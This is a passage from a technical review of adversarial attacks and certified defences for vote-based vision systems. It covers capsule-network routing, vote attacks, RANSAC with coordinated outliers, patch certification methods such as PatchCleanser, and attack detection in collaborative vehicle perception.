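Now suppose a perturbation subtracts 0.5 from the first coordinate of every vote for the true class and adds 0.5 to the first coordinate of every vote for the false class. The true votes become (0.5, 0) four times. The false votes become (1.5, 0), (−0.5, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). With equal weights, both sums are (1, 0), so the classes tie at a length of 0.50.

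The update then compares each vote with its class's current output, (0.5, 0) in both cases. Every true vote gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in its score. The false votes gain 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The first part therefore shifts towards the false class, with a coupling coefficient of 0.62, the second shifts away from it, with 0.38, and the other two stay at 0.5. The new sum for the false class is

$$0.62\times1.5-0.38\times0.5+0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5\approx1.24,$$

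which squashes to 0.61. The sum for the true class is still 1, so its length stays at 0.50. A third round widens the gap.

| Routing round | Unaltered: true | Unaltered: false | Altered: true | Altered: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The true class loses even though its four votes are still identical and one of the votes for the false class points the wrong way. Longer votes count for more in the 2017 design, and the longest vote in the altered image is for the false class. Routing can also overturn a correct answer. If the perturbation shifts the votes by 0.45 instead of 0.5, the true class leads by 0.55 to 0.45 with equal weights, but by the third round the false class leads by 0.62 to 0.58.

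The votes in this example were chosen to illustrate the point. If the original false votes had been (0, 1) twice and (0, −1) twice, the shift of 0.5 would have produced a tie that no number of rounds could break. The example also lets the attacker move the votes freely, whereas a real attacker can move them only by changing pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with a limit of 0.031 on each, the changes can add up to about 95. If the response were linear, closing a gap of 1 between the average votes, as in the example, would require the gap to shrink by an average of only about 0.01 per unit of change in a pixel value. Whether trained networks respond that strongly is an empirical question.

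### Four attacks on matched networks

Felix Michels and three colleagues tested this in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on each of four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Unlike Hinton and colleagues, they matched the two networks' accuracy on unaltered images. The accuracies differed by at most a quarter of a percentage point, and on CIFAR-10 the convolutional network scored 88.22% and the capsule network 88.21%.

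They used four attacks with no fixed limit on the perturbation and measured how large a perturbation each one needed. The first two were DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which they aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. The third, the boundary attack, uses no gradients. It starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and takes random steps towards the original, keeping only those that leave the image misclassified. The fourth looks for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the network on many images. It repeatedly averages FGSM perturbations for images the network still classifies correctly, and stops once accuracy falls below 50%.

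Michels and colleagues used $\operatorname{arctanh}(2F-1)$, where $F$ is the length of the class capsule, as the raw score of each class in the Carlini-Wagner attack. With the 2017 squashing function, this equals the logarithm of the capsule's length before squashing, so the attack avoids the region where squashing flattens the gradient.

The table gives the average $L_2$ size of the perturbations. A larger number means that the network was harder to fool.

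| Attack | Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Convolutional | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| | Capsule | 1.82 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Boundary | Convolutional | 3.07 | 1.24 | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| | Capsule | 3.26 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepFool | Convolutional | 1.07 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| | Capsule | 2.02 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Universal | Convolutional | 6.71 | 2.61 | 2.46 | 2.45 |
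| | Capsule | 11.45 | 5.31 | 8.59 | 2.70 |

The capsule network was harder to fool in nine of the sixteen comparisons, including all four on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the datasets, it was easier to fool with every attack except the universal one. Michels and colleagues call the Carlini-Wagner figures their main result because that attack fooled the capsule network with smaller perturbations. It did so on three datasets, though the difference on Fashion-MNIST was only 0.01.

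The capsule network's best figures come from DeepFool and the universal attack, but there is reason to distrust the DeepFool figures. A targeted attack should need a larger perturbation than an untargeted one such as DeepFool, which only has to reach the nearest wrong class. The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack did need a larger perturbation on the convolutional network for all four datasets, but on the capsule network it needed a smaller one for three of them (0.60 against 0.80 on SVHN, for example). So DeepFool was missing smaller perturbations. Its linear approximation is probably less accurate for a network with several rounds of routing.

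This doesn't establish that the convolutional network is more robust. The smallest average perturbation that any of the three single-image attacks achieved was still larger for the capsule network on MNIST (1.82 against 1.07), Fashion-MNIST (0.50 against 0.31) and SVHN (0.60 against 0.41). But the capsule network's three figures all come from the targeted attack, and an untargeted version would probably have found smaller perturbations. The conclusion that capsule networks "can be fooled as easily" is therefore stronger than the table supports. The results show that the ranking depends on the attack and the dataset, and Michels and colleagues add that it is hard to decide which type of network is more vulnerable.

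### Attacking the votes directly

If routing makes the gradient a poor guide, an attacker can leave routing out of the calculation. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, did this. (Gu and Tresp were also two of the authors of the 2021 comparison of capsule and convolutional networks.)

They first built an ordinary attack as a baseline. It takes the logarithm of each class capsule's length as the raw score of that class, and uses PGD or a similar method to raise the usual classification loss. The gradient has to pass back through every round of routing. The vote attack replaces the routed output with a plain average of the $N$ votes for each class:

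$$Z_j=\log\left\|\,g\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat u_{j|i}(x+\delta)\Big)\right\|,$$

where $g$ is the squashing function. The attacker raises the loss on these scores and then shows the finished image to the complete network, routing included. The attack counts as successful only if the complete network gets the image wrong. It rests on the fact that each vote already belongs to a particular class, so moving the votes should also move the weights that routing computes from them.

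For their main experiments, Gu, Wu and Tresp compared ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, with a capsule network that uses the same layers to produce its primary capsules. Each of the 1,024 primary capsules casts a vote of 16 numbers for each of the ten classes. The two networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered images. ResNet-18 scored 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, and the capsule network scored 92.8% and 94.2%. The $L_\infty$ limit on changes to an image was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN, or about 8 and 12 of the 255 brightness levels. For DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, the limit was an $L_2$ size of 1. All results are averages over five runs.

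The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The momentum method is a version of BIM that carries part of each step's direction into the next.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 | Capsule outputs | Capsule votes | SVHN: ResNet-18 | Capsule outputs | Capsule votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.60 | 44.55 | 26.21 | 14.57 | 58.32 | 49.16 |
| BIM | 0.15 | 24.43 | 8.12 | 2.90 | 50.25 | 31.46 |
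| Momentum | 0 | 21.69 | 9.20 | 0.06 | 40.09 | 14.22 |
| PGD | 0 | 17.30 | 4.83 | 0.06 | 34.82 | 8.11 |
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 26.55 | 20.83 | 3.05 | 45.76 | 39.31 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.24 | 18.91 | 6.66 | 2.16 | 44.29 | 27.94 |

Attacking the votes worked better than attacking the outputs in all twelve comparisons. Under PGD, it removed nearly three-quarters of the capsule network's remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than three-quarters on SVHN. The vote attack was more effective even though it changed the images by about the same amount. Among CIFAR-10 images that both attacks fooled, the average $L_2$ size of the PGD perturbation was 1.10 for the output attack and 1.12 for the vote attack.

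The vote attack was also better at making the network predict a specific wrong class. Gu, Wu and Tresp picked the wrong class at random and ran PGD towards it. On CIFAR-10, attacking the outputs succeeded on 65.9% of images and attacking the votes on 75.4%. On SVHN, the figures were 68.9% and 91.7%. Targeted attacks on ResNet-18 succeeded almost every time on both datasets, so the capsule network did make such attacks harder, at least for these methods.

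Gu, Wu and Tresp conjecture that routing obscures the gradient and that leaving routing out restores a useful direction. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because the vote attack also replaces a weighted sum with an average. With ten classes and equal coupling coefficients, the weighted sum of 1,024 votes is about 100 times as long as their average. Squashing flattens the gradient for long inputs, so the attack on the outputs can get very little gradient from a long true-class capsule and work mostly by raising the other classes. Avoiding this problem may explain part of the vote attack's success. A test that rescaled the routed sum before squashing would help to separate the two causes.

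Small changes in how the attack combined the votes could make it much weaker. Squashing each vote before averaging gave a robust accuracy of 4.06% on CIFAR-10 under PGD, about the same as the main version. But computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses left robust accuracy at 43.31%, making the attack far less effective than one on the outputs. Gu, Wu and Tresp explain that a few strong votes then dominate the gradient. Someone who had tried only this version could have reported that the network resisted an attack on its votes.

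### Evidence of masking from transferred images

The same experiments contain a further sign that the capsule network's own gradients are a poor guide for attacks. Gu, Wu and Tresp used PGD to make adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-18, showed them to the capsule network, and report a success rate of 97.5%. Attacks made with full access to the capsule network did worse. Direct PGD on its outputs left 17.3% of images correctly classified, and the vote attack left 4.8%.

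The rates may not cover exactly the same images, so the small difference between the transfer attack and the vote attack may not be meaningful. The much larger difference between the transfer attack and the output attack is a clear sign of gradient masking. The attack probably transfers so well because both networks use the layers of ResNet-18, as Gu, Wu and Tresp point out. Images made on VGG19, a convolutional network with a different design, fooled the capsule network 80.4% of the time.

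Michels and colleagues had found much weaker transfer. Images from their three single-image attacks fooled the other type of network at most 26.1% of the time, and most rates were below 15%. But those attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works, so they stop just past the boundary between two classes, and another network's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. PGD keeps increasing the loss until the perturbation reaches the allowed limit, which makes transfer more likely.

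Small changes of pose also weakened the capsule network's remaining robustness. Moving the CIFAR-10 test images by up to two pixels and rotating them by up to 15 degrees cut its accuracy from 92.8% to 86.1% without an attack, from 17.3% to 5.8% under PGD on the outputs, and from 4.8% to 1.2% under the vote attack. The capsules' supposed ability to cope well with such changes did not carry over to attacked images.

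### What happens to the votes

Gu, Wu and Tresp also looked at how the votes changed in the CIFAR-10 network. For each image, they computed the cosine of the angle between every vote and the output capsule of its class. A vote with a cosine near 1 points the same way as the output, one with a negative cosine points against it, and one with a cosine near zero contributes almost nothing. They sorted the votes into 100 bins by cosine and recorded the number of votes in each bin, their average length, and the weight routing gave them.

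On unaltered images, most votes for the true class have a positive cosine with that class's output capsule. When PGD attacks the outputs, most of these cosines are close to zero, meaning the votes are nearly at right angles to the capsule they are meant to support. Random votes in 16 dimensions would look much the same, since their cosines with any fixed direction average zero and typically lie within about 0.25 of zero. So the attack breaks up the cluster of votes that routing is supposed to find.

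Gu, Wu and Tresp define the strongest false class as the wrong class with the highest output. The attack lengthens the votes that point the same way as that class's output, and their coupling coefficients rise. As in the worked example, longer votes for the false class get more weight, although the real attack does this with 1,024 votes at once.

The vote attack makes both changes larger. The true class gets fewer votes with a positive cosine and more with a negative one. For the false class, the votes with a cosine near 1 become longer still and gain more weight. This is the best direct evidence that attackers can steer agreement, because routing gives extra weight to votes for something that isn't in the picture. The result doesn't show that routing made the attack succeed, since longer votes for the false class would also raise a plain average.

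Even under the vote attack, the capsule network kept more accuracy than ResNet-18. Gu, Wu and Tresp declined to call it more robust, because its additional learned parameters (about 1.3 million in the vote-producing matrices alone) might account for some of the difference, and a stronger attack might remove the rest. They suggest certified accuracy as a way to settle the question. The vote attack also makes detectors that rebuild the image from the winning capsule less effective. It still beats the output attack on networks that have had adversarial training, but by a smaller margin.

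### Attacks that use no gradients

An attack that uses only the network's outputs avoids the problem of misleading gradients. *CapsAttacks* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) presents one against a capsule network that recognises German traffic signs. The attacker sees the probabilities of all 43 classes but nothing inside the network, and tries to raise the probability of a chosen wrong sign.

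In each round, the attacker picks 100 candidate pixels per colour channel from areas where brightness varies a lot, because people are less likely to notice changes there. The attacker tests whether slightly brightening or darkening each one does more to narrow the gap between the wrong sign and the leading one, then applies the 20 changes that narrow it most. The attack stops when the total change, weighted more heavily in smooth areas, passes a limit meant to represent what a person would notice.

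On a picture of a 120 km/h sign, the capsule network switched to its second choice, "double curve", after 13 rounds, with the noise still within the limit, but it did not switch to its fifth choice within the limit. On a picture of a "children crossing" sign, the noise passed the limit after five rounds, and the attack succeeded only after 21, when the noise was easy to see. A nine-layer convolutional network classified both pictures correctly until the noise had passed the limit. A five-layer one misclassified the first picture within the limit and the second before any attack. Marchisio and colleagues concluded that the capsule network was more robust than the five-layer network and slightly less robust than the nine-layer one.

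Two pictures are far too few for a ranking, but they show that an attacker can fool a capsule network without its gradients. The networks' probabilities are also hard to compare. The capsule network gave its leading class a probability of only about 0.04 in both cases, while the nine-layer network gave more than 0.95. If the probabilities came from applying a softmax to 43 capsule lengths between 0 and 1, none could exceed about 0.06, however clear the image. The capsule network's low confidence may therefore be a poor measure of how close it was to changing its answer.

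Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2023) extended the study in *SeVuc*, comparing DeepCaps, an 18-layer capsule network, with a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The two had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images (91.52% and 91.48%), but this time the researchers judged the capsule network more robust. That counts against any claim that capsule networks are always as easy to fool as convolutional ones. Gradient masking can't explain the result, because the attack uses no gradients.

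### Other kinds of capsule

The strongest results against capsule networks concern dynamic routing, the 2017 design, and don't necessarily apply to EM routing. The shift in the worked example would fail against EM routing because the shift doesn't change the spread of each class's votes.

To change the spread, the attacker could move two of the true votes to (1, 0.5) and the other two to (1, −0.5). Their average is still (1, 0), so with equal weights the 2017 network would give the true class the same length as before, 0.80. In an EM network, the spread in the second coordinate would rise from zero to 0.5 and make the true class less active. The vote attack averages the votes, which would hide this spread. Gu, Wu and Tresp acknowledge that their attack needs adapting, suggest targeting the separate activation of each capsule, and leave this to future work. *Effectiveness of the Recent Advances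 in Capsule Networks* (2022), which reviews newer routing methods, describes much the same evidence on EM routing as was available in 2018.

Another design, the stacked capsule autoencoder of 2019, has no routing procedure at all. One part of the network finds parts and their poses, and a second combines them into object capsules, each with a probability that its object is present. A simple clustering method then turns those probabilities into a class. Dai and Xiong (2020), in *An Evasion Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder*, attacked it by making the true object seem absent. They selected the set $S$ of object capsules with above-average activity on the original image and searched for a perturbation $p$ that minimised

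$$\|p\|_2+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}E_i(x+p),$$

where $E_i$ is the presence probability of object capsule $i$ and $\alpha$ balances a small perturbation against a low presence. For each image they adjusted $\alpha$ and kept the smallest perturbation that changed the class.

Dai and Xiong tried this on 5,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets, with two versions of the classifier, and it succeeded every time. The average $L_2$ size of the perturbation on MNIST was 1.08 with one classifier and 1.18 with the other. DeepFool needed about the same, 1.07, on the convolutional network of Michels and colleagues, although the set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison. The results on the other two datasets are weaker evidence about agreement between parts, because the autoencoder classified poorly there even without an attack, reaching about 63% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and at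 most 60% on ten kinds of traffic sign. Dai and Xiong didn't attack a convolutional network for comparison, so their study shows that the autoencoder is vulnerable but not how its vulnerability compares with that of an ordinary network.

Developers of newer capsule networks don't always test them with attacks on the votes. Hu and colleagues tested their multi-scale network only with FGSM and BIM, although a vote attack could be adapted to it with little change. An attacker could replace the weighted sum of the coarse capsules' votes in the final routing block with a plain average and calculate the gradient from that. This would show whether the large version keeps its high accuracy under attack when the agreement scores in that block no longer affect the gradient.

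## The view that voting protects only when the attacker reaches few votes

Counting votes can guarantee the right answer only if the attacker controls a limited number of them. On this third view, the number of votes one attack can reach matters more than how closely the votes match. That number depends on both the attack and the system, and a patch reaches far fewer votes than a faint change to every pixel.

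### Scattered and coordinated outliers

RANSAC can tolerate more outliers than inliers. Suppose 40 of 100 point matches between two photographs are true and the other 60 are false and scattered. A wrong model fits the four matches that produced it and perhaps a few others by chance, while the true model fits 40. The search also takes little computation, because 178 random samples of four matches give a 99% chance that at least one sample contains only true matches.

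But 41 false matches are enough to defeat the same 40 true ones if they all fit a single false model. Theirs is then the largest consensus set. More generally, suppose there are $T$ true matches, and the attacker destroys $r$ of them and plants $q$ false ones that agree with each other. The false model wins when

$$q>T-r.$$

An attacker who can turn true matches into false ones removes a true match and adds a false one with each change. Then $r=q$, and redirecting 21 of the 40 matches is enough, since only 19 true ones remain. How hard this is in a real scene depends on how the system finds its matches.

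The inequality assumes that no match fits both models. If $h$ of the surviving true matches also fit the false model, they count as votes for both models, and the attacker needs only $q>T-r-h$.

### Proofs about RANSAC

Maunu and Lerman (2019), in *Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers*, proved a condition of this kind for a simplified problem. The inliers lie exactly on a flat subspace of dimension $d$ through the origin (a line for $d=1$, a plane for $d=2$), and any $d$ of them are enough to determine it. The outliers may be anywhere else. The true subspace is then sure to contain more points than any other if

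$$N_{\text{in}}>N_{\text{out}}+d-1.$$

The attacker does best by putting all the outliers on one line through the origin. A false subspace can contain that whole line and still pass through $d-1$ inliers, which accounts for the extra term. If the true plane has 40 inliers and the attacker plants 38 outliers on such a line, the best false plane contains those outliers and one inlier, for a total of 39 points, so the true plane wins. With 39 outliers there is a tie, and with 40 the false plane wins.

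If the outliers are instead so scattered that no false subspace contains more than $d$ points, then $d+1$ inliers are enough, no matter how many outliers there are. For example, three inliers on a plane would outvote a thousand scattered outliers, at least without measurement noise.

The condition that any $d$ inliers determine the subspace is essential. Suppose 39 of the 40 true points lie on one line and the other lies off it. Two outliers in a single new direction are then enough, because the plane through them and the line contains 41 points. Maunu and Lerman give a general version of this example, in which two outliers defeat any number of inliers. A vision system could come close to this situation if nearly all its matches came from a narrow strip of the image, such as the edge of a roof. Those matches would support the true camera position and many false ones almost equally well.

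The true subspace can be hard to find even when it is known to contain the most points. Maunu and Lerman show that RANSAC needs about $(N/N_{\text{in}})^d$ samples on average. With a bare majority of inliers, this is about $2^d$, or roughly 1,000 samples for $d=10$ and a trillion for $d=40$. If the inliers outnumber the outliers by $d$ to one, the average is $(1+1/d)^d$, which stays below 2.72 for every $d$.

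Other algorithms can't entirely avoid long running times. When a $d$-dimensional subspace lies in a space of $d+1$ dimensions, the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently) once the share of inliers is a fixed fraction below $d/(d+1)$, which is 91% for $d=10$. But in most geometric problems in vision, the exponent is small. Estimating the fundamental matrix takes seven matches per sample, so if just over half the matches are true, it takes about 128 samples on average to find one with only true matches. For such problems, the main danger is that the attacker gets the larger consensus set, not that the search takes too long.

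Chen, Ma and Fattahi (2025), in *RANSAC Revisited*, tested RANSAC against coordinated outliers. In their theory, an attacker can inspect all the data and replace a share of the points with anything. Their experiment used 500 points in 100 dimensions. The clean points lay in a 10-dimensional subspace, and the outliers lay in a 2-dimensional one at right angles to it. As the share of outliers rose, RANSAC held up better than four other established methods, most of which failed quickly because they rely on the outliers having no structure.

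In the same experiments, RANSAC failed badly when Chen and colleagues set the subspace dimension one too high, presumably because the spare dimension can take in an outlier. Random noise on the inliers also made it much less accurate. With 20% outliers, its running time grew a thousandfold as the true dimension went from 10 to 40. Maunu and Lerman's formula predicts most of that growth, since $1.25^{30}$ is about 800. Chen and colleagues' improved method, RANSAC+, first finds a rough subspace, whose dimension was at most about twice the true one in their tests, and then searches only inside it. The second stage still takes time exponential in the true dimension.

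### Counting the votes that a patch can reach

The idea also applies to image classifiers under patch attack. Suppose each vote comes from one region of the image, and a patch can affect at most $D$ votes. At worst, all $D$ were for the right class and the attacker moves them all to the runner-up. The right class loses $D$ votes and the runner-up gains $D$, so the lead shrinks by $2D$. A class that led by more than $2D$ therefore still wins.

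This proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses the pixels, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and gradient masking cannot inflate the result. It holds only if there are limits on how many votes the patch reaches and how much each vote can count.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, built a classifier that meets both requirements. A neural network receives one vertical band of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out. The band shifts one pixel at a time, wrapping around at the edge, until it has started at every column, so an image 32 pixels wide produces 32 bands. For each band, the network can vote for one class, several classes or none, but it can give each class at most one vote.

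A patch $m$ pixels wide overlaps $m+s-1$ bands of width $s$ pixels, so $D=8$ for a 5-pixel patch and 4-pixel bands. With 32 votes in total, the right class therefore needs a lead of 16, or 17 if a tie would go to its rival. A result of 25 votes to 7 is certified, but 20 to 12 isn't. If the other votes are split among several classes, 19 votes are enough as long as no other class has more than two.

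Wider bands show the network more of the object but let a patch affect more votes. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on 5,000 validation images from CIFAR-10, with a 5 by 5 patch.

| Band width (pixels) | Votes a patch can touch | Lead needed, out of 32 | Accuracy without attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6 | 50.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.0 | 58.1 |
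| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.7 | 52.9 |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3 | 45.1 |

In the last row, the certificate requires near-unanimity, and 45% of the images still met that requirement. On separate test images, the 4-pixel version had a certified accuracy of 57.6% and an ordinary accuracy of 83.8%. The only earlier certified defence against patches, by Chiang and colleagues, had reached 30.3% certified and 47.8% ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of images against a 42 by 42 patch, with an ordinary accuracy of 44.6%.

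The number of votes a patch reaches depends heavily on the shape of the regions. Levine and Feizi also tried an older scheme in which each vote comes from pixels scattered at random over the image. With 25 pixels per vote, a 5 by 5 patch touches nearly half the votes. A band 4 pixels wide contains 128 pixels, but the same patch touches only a quarter of the bands. The scattered scheme never certified more than 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images.

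### Masking the patch

*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) divides the leading certified defences into those that take a majority vote over small regions, as Levine and Feizi do, and those that mask pixels. PatchGuard, which Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines features of both. Levine and Feizi say its certificate is tighter than theirs.

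PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields, so each internal feature depends on only a small area of the image. A patch can then corrupt only a few neighbouring features, but it may give them enormous values. Suppose ten features each contribute 1 to the true class and 0 to a false one. A patch that reaches two of them might change each one's contribution to 0 for the true class and 100 for the false class. Simply adding up the contributions would then give the false class 200 and the true class 8.

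PatchGuard addresses this with robust masking. For each class, it leaves out the window of features that contributes most to that class's score. The false class loses both corrupted features and drops to 0, while the true class loses at most two more good features and keeps at least 6. Masking thus limits each region's influence, as Levine and Feizi do by giving each band only one vote.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, puts the masks on the image itself and works with any classifier. It uses a set of masks large enough, and close enough together, that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. The procedure then has two rounds:

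1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the predictions agree, return that class.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If all these predictions agree with the dissenting one, return the dissenter's class. If no dissenter passes this test, return the majority class.

An image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one mask covers it completely. The image under that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the prediction is right, and the first round can't end in unanimous agreement on a wrong class. A wrong minority prediction can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right prediction. If the right class is in the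 minority, the mask that covers the patch passes the second round, since every second prediction is also right.

Unlike a majority vote, this procedure works even if the patch corrupts all but one of the first-round predictions. But the classifier has to be right under every pair of masks, and the defender needs an upper limit on the patch's size.

According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser reached a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.9%. The survey also reports that PatchCleanser had much better certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figure is no longer the record. *CertMask* (2025) still used PatchCleanser as its state-of-the-art baseline, but *MRCert* (2026) named two later methods as state of the art, PatchCURE for masking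 and CrossCert for voting over regions. Comparisons depend heavily on patch size. *CertMask* considers patches of 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels on ImageNet, and of 0.4% and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

The classifier can matter as much as the masking procedure. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of traffic-sign images with one normally trained network and 4.8% with another, because the networks often failed on masked signs. Training them on masked images raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Each image took 666 runs of the classifier, one for each single mask and each pair of masks from a set of 36.

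Attacks can fail even when certified accuracy is low. With the normally trained networks, the same system classified 72.8% and 74.6% of images correctly under an actual patch attack. But that attack targeted the undefended network, so an adaptive attack might do more damage. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compared the guarantees of defences that detect patches with their performance under actual attacks. For several masking methods, the certified and measured success rates were much closer on ImageNet than on traffic signs.

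The guarantees also depend on the attacker keeping to the stated limits. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that assumptions about the size and placement of patches often fail in practice, for example in medical images, where artefacts can be irregular and spread over several regions. Even a second patch can seriously weaken a guarantee based on counting votes. In Levine and Feizi's 32-vote classifier, two separate 5-pixel patches can affect 16 votes, so only a unanimous result could be certified.

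### When every pixel can change

An $L_\infty$ perturbation may change every pixel slightly, so it touches all 32 bands. With $D=32$, the right class would need a lead of more than 64 votes when only 32 are cast, which is impossible. Masking also fails, because a mask that leaves part of the image visible can't cover the whole perturbation. Other defences add random noise to certify robustness to small $L_2$ changes across the whole image, but their proofs compare probability distributions instead of counting untouched votes.

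An attack can fail even without a guarantee against it, so Levine and Feizi ran one. Under an iterative $L_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10, their voting classifier was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network. Part of the gap may come from its lower accuracy before any attack. Still, as the third view predicts, the classifier was much more robust than the undefended network to patches but no more robust to a perturbation that reached every vote.

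Capsule networks with dynamic routing don't qualify for the certificate even against patches. In the 2017 network, a single central pixel can influence every vote. Changing one vote also changes the weights that routing gives the others, so it can affect more than that vote's own contribution. A certifiable version would need capsules that each take input from a small region, and a limit on how much any one capsule could change the result.

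### Robots that check their teammates

An attack may also come through a compromised team member. Li and colleagues studied vehicles that share what their laser scanners detect so that each can see around obstacles. A malicious vehicle can add a perturbation to its message that makes another vehicle's detector report nonexistent objects or miss real ones. Their defence, ROBOSAC, adapts RANSAC to this setting.

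The vehicle first detects objects using only its own sensors. It then picks $s$ teammates at random, combines their messages with its own data, and detects objects again. If the two sets of detections are similar enough, it accepts the combined result. If not, it draws another group. If no group passes within the allowed number of draws, it uses its own detections. Li and colleagues set the number of draws by RANSAC's formula, replacing the share of inliers with the share of honest teammates. If a fifth of the teammates are attackers, the vehicle needs seven draws for a 99% chance of picking a group of three honest ones.

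The formula overestimates the chance of drawing an honest group when the team is small. Li and colleagues tested it on a scene with six vehicles, so each had five teammates. If one teammate is an attacker, a random group of four is honest with a probability of 0.2, but the formula uses $0.8^4$, or 0.41. It therefore allows only nine draws, which succeed with a probability of 87% rather than 99%. Li and colleagues measured 89%. With two attackers and groups of three, the exact probability and the measured rate are both 86%. Schönberger and colleagues corrected the same approximation in RANSAC, but it makes a much bigger difference with five teammates.

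ROBOSAC worked well against the attacks that Li and colleagues tried. They scored the detections by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed and false objects. A vehicle with no defence and one attacker among the five teammates scored 39.7, far below the 63.5 it scored alone. With ROBOSAC, it scored 69.8 using a single draw per frame and 77.3 using up to seven. It would have scored 78.0 with three teammates known to be honest.

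ROBOSAC also handled a change of attack better than adversarial training did. A detector trained on PGD attacks scored 75.6 against PGD but only 43.2 against the Carlini-Wagner attack. ROBOSAC scored 77.9 against PGD and 74.5 against Carlini-Wagner.

ROBOSAC doesn't need an honest majority, because the vehicle trusts its own sensors and checks its teammates against them. If four of the five teammates are attackers, it can still find the honest one, and the formula allows 21 draws for this. But the vehicle needs its teammates because it can't see everything itself, so it has to accept some differences from its own view, and an attacker can try to hide a false object among them. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a subtle attack might get through this way, and said they knew of none.

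Later attacks do get through. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, using simulated traffic with three to five connected vehicles. The basic attack disturbs the whole message. Blind-area confusion concentrates on places the victim can't see. Ray-casting adds or removes one chosen vehicle. Their own attack, MVIG, does the same but first learns which places the honest vehicles see poorly. They also tested CAD, a defence in which vehicles exchange maps of free, occupied and unseen space and compare them square by square.

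| Attack | Loss of average precision without defence (points) | Attacks stopped by ROBOSAC (%) | Attacks stopped by CAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Blind-area confusion | 16.7 | 23.0 | 90.5 |
| Ray-casting, adds a vehicle | 1.9 | 12.0 | 83.5 |
| Ray-casting, removes a vehicle | 3.6 | 14.2 | 90.1 |
| MVIG, adds a vehicle | 1.8 | 14.8 | 32.0 |
| MVIG, removes a vehicle | 4.2 | 12.2 | 78.2 |

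ROBOSAC compares whole sets of detections, so it detects an attack that ruins most of them but usually misses one that changes a single vehicle. Even one false vehicle in the road may make a car brake. Against ROBOSAC, MVIG did slightly worse than ray-casting at adding a vehicle and slightly better at removing one, so attackers gained little from MVIG's extra planning. CP-Guard and GCP, which also compare overall detections, stopped only 12% to 21% of the ray-casting and MVIG attacks. A version of ROBOSAC that also checks consistency over time stopped 37% to 39% of these attacks when they lasted three extra frames.

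CAD did much better because it checks each place separately, but MVIG exploits places that few honest vehicles can check. CAD stopped 15.1% of MVIG's false vehicles with one honest vehicle in the network, 32.0% with two, and 36.2% with three. Removing a real vehicle was harder for the attacker, since the vehicle's position is fixed and honest teammates can often see it. Even a large majority of honest vehicles has no vote on a spot that none of them can see.

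## Whether the routing step itself adds robustness

Dynamic routing does not limit how many votes an attack can affect, so any protection it gives must come from how it reweights them. Researchers can test for such protection by training the same network with and without routing and attacking both versions.

Agreement between votes still affects the result when routing is removed. Every vote keeps its initial coupling coefficient, and the network adds the votes up. A hundred votes of length 1 add up to a vector of length 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if they point in random directions. The longest output decides the class, so votes that agree still have an advantage, but they don't get the extra weight that routing would give them in later rounds.

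### DeepCaps against ResNet20

Whether capsule networks are more robust than convolutional networks depends on the dataset. *RobCaps* compares DeepCaps, an 18-layer capsule network, with ResNet20, a standard 20-layer convolutional network. The table gives their accuracy under PGD attack.

| Dataset | Limit on each pixel | DeepCaps (%) | ResNet20 (%) |
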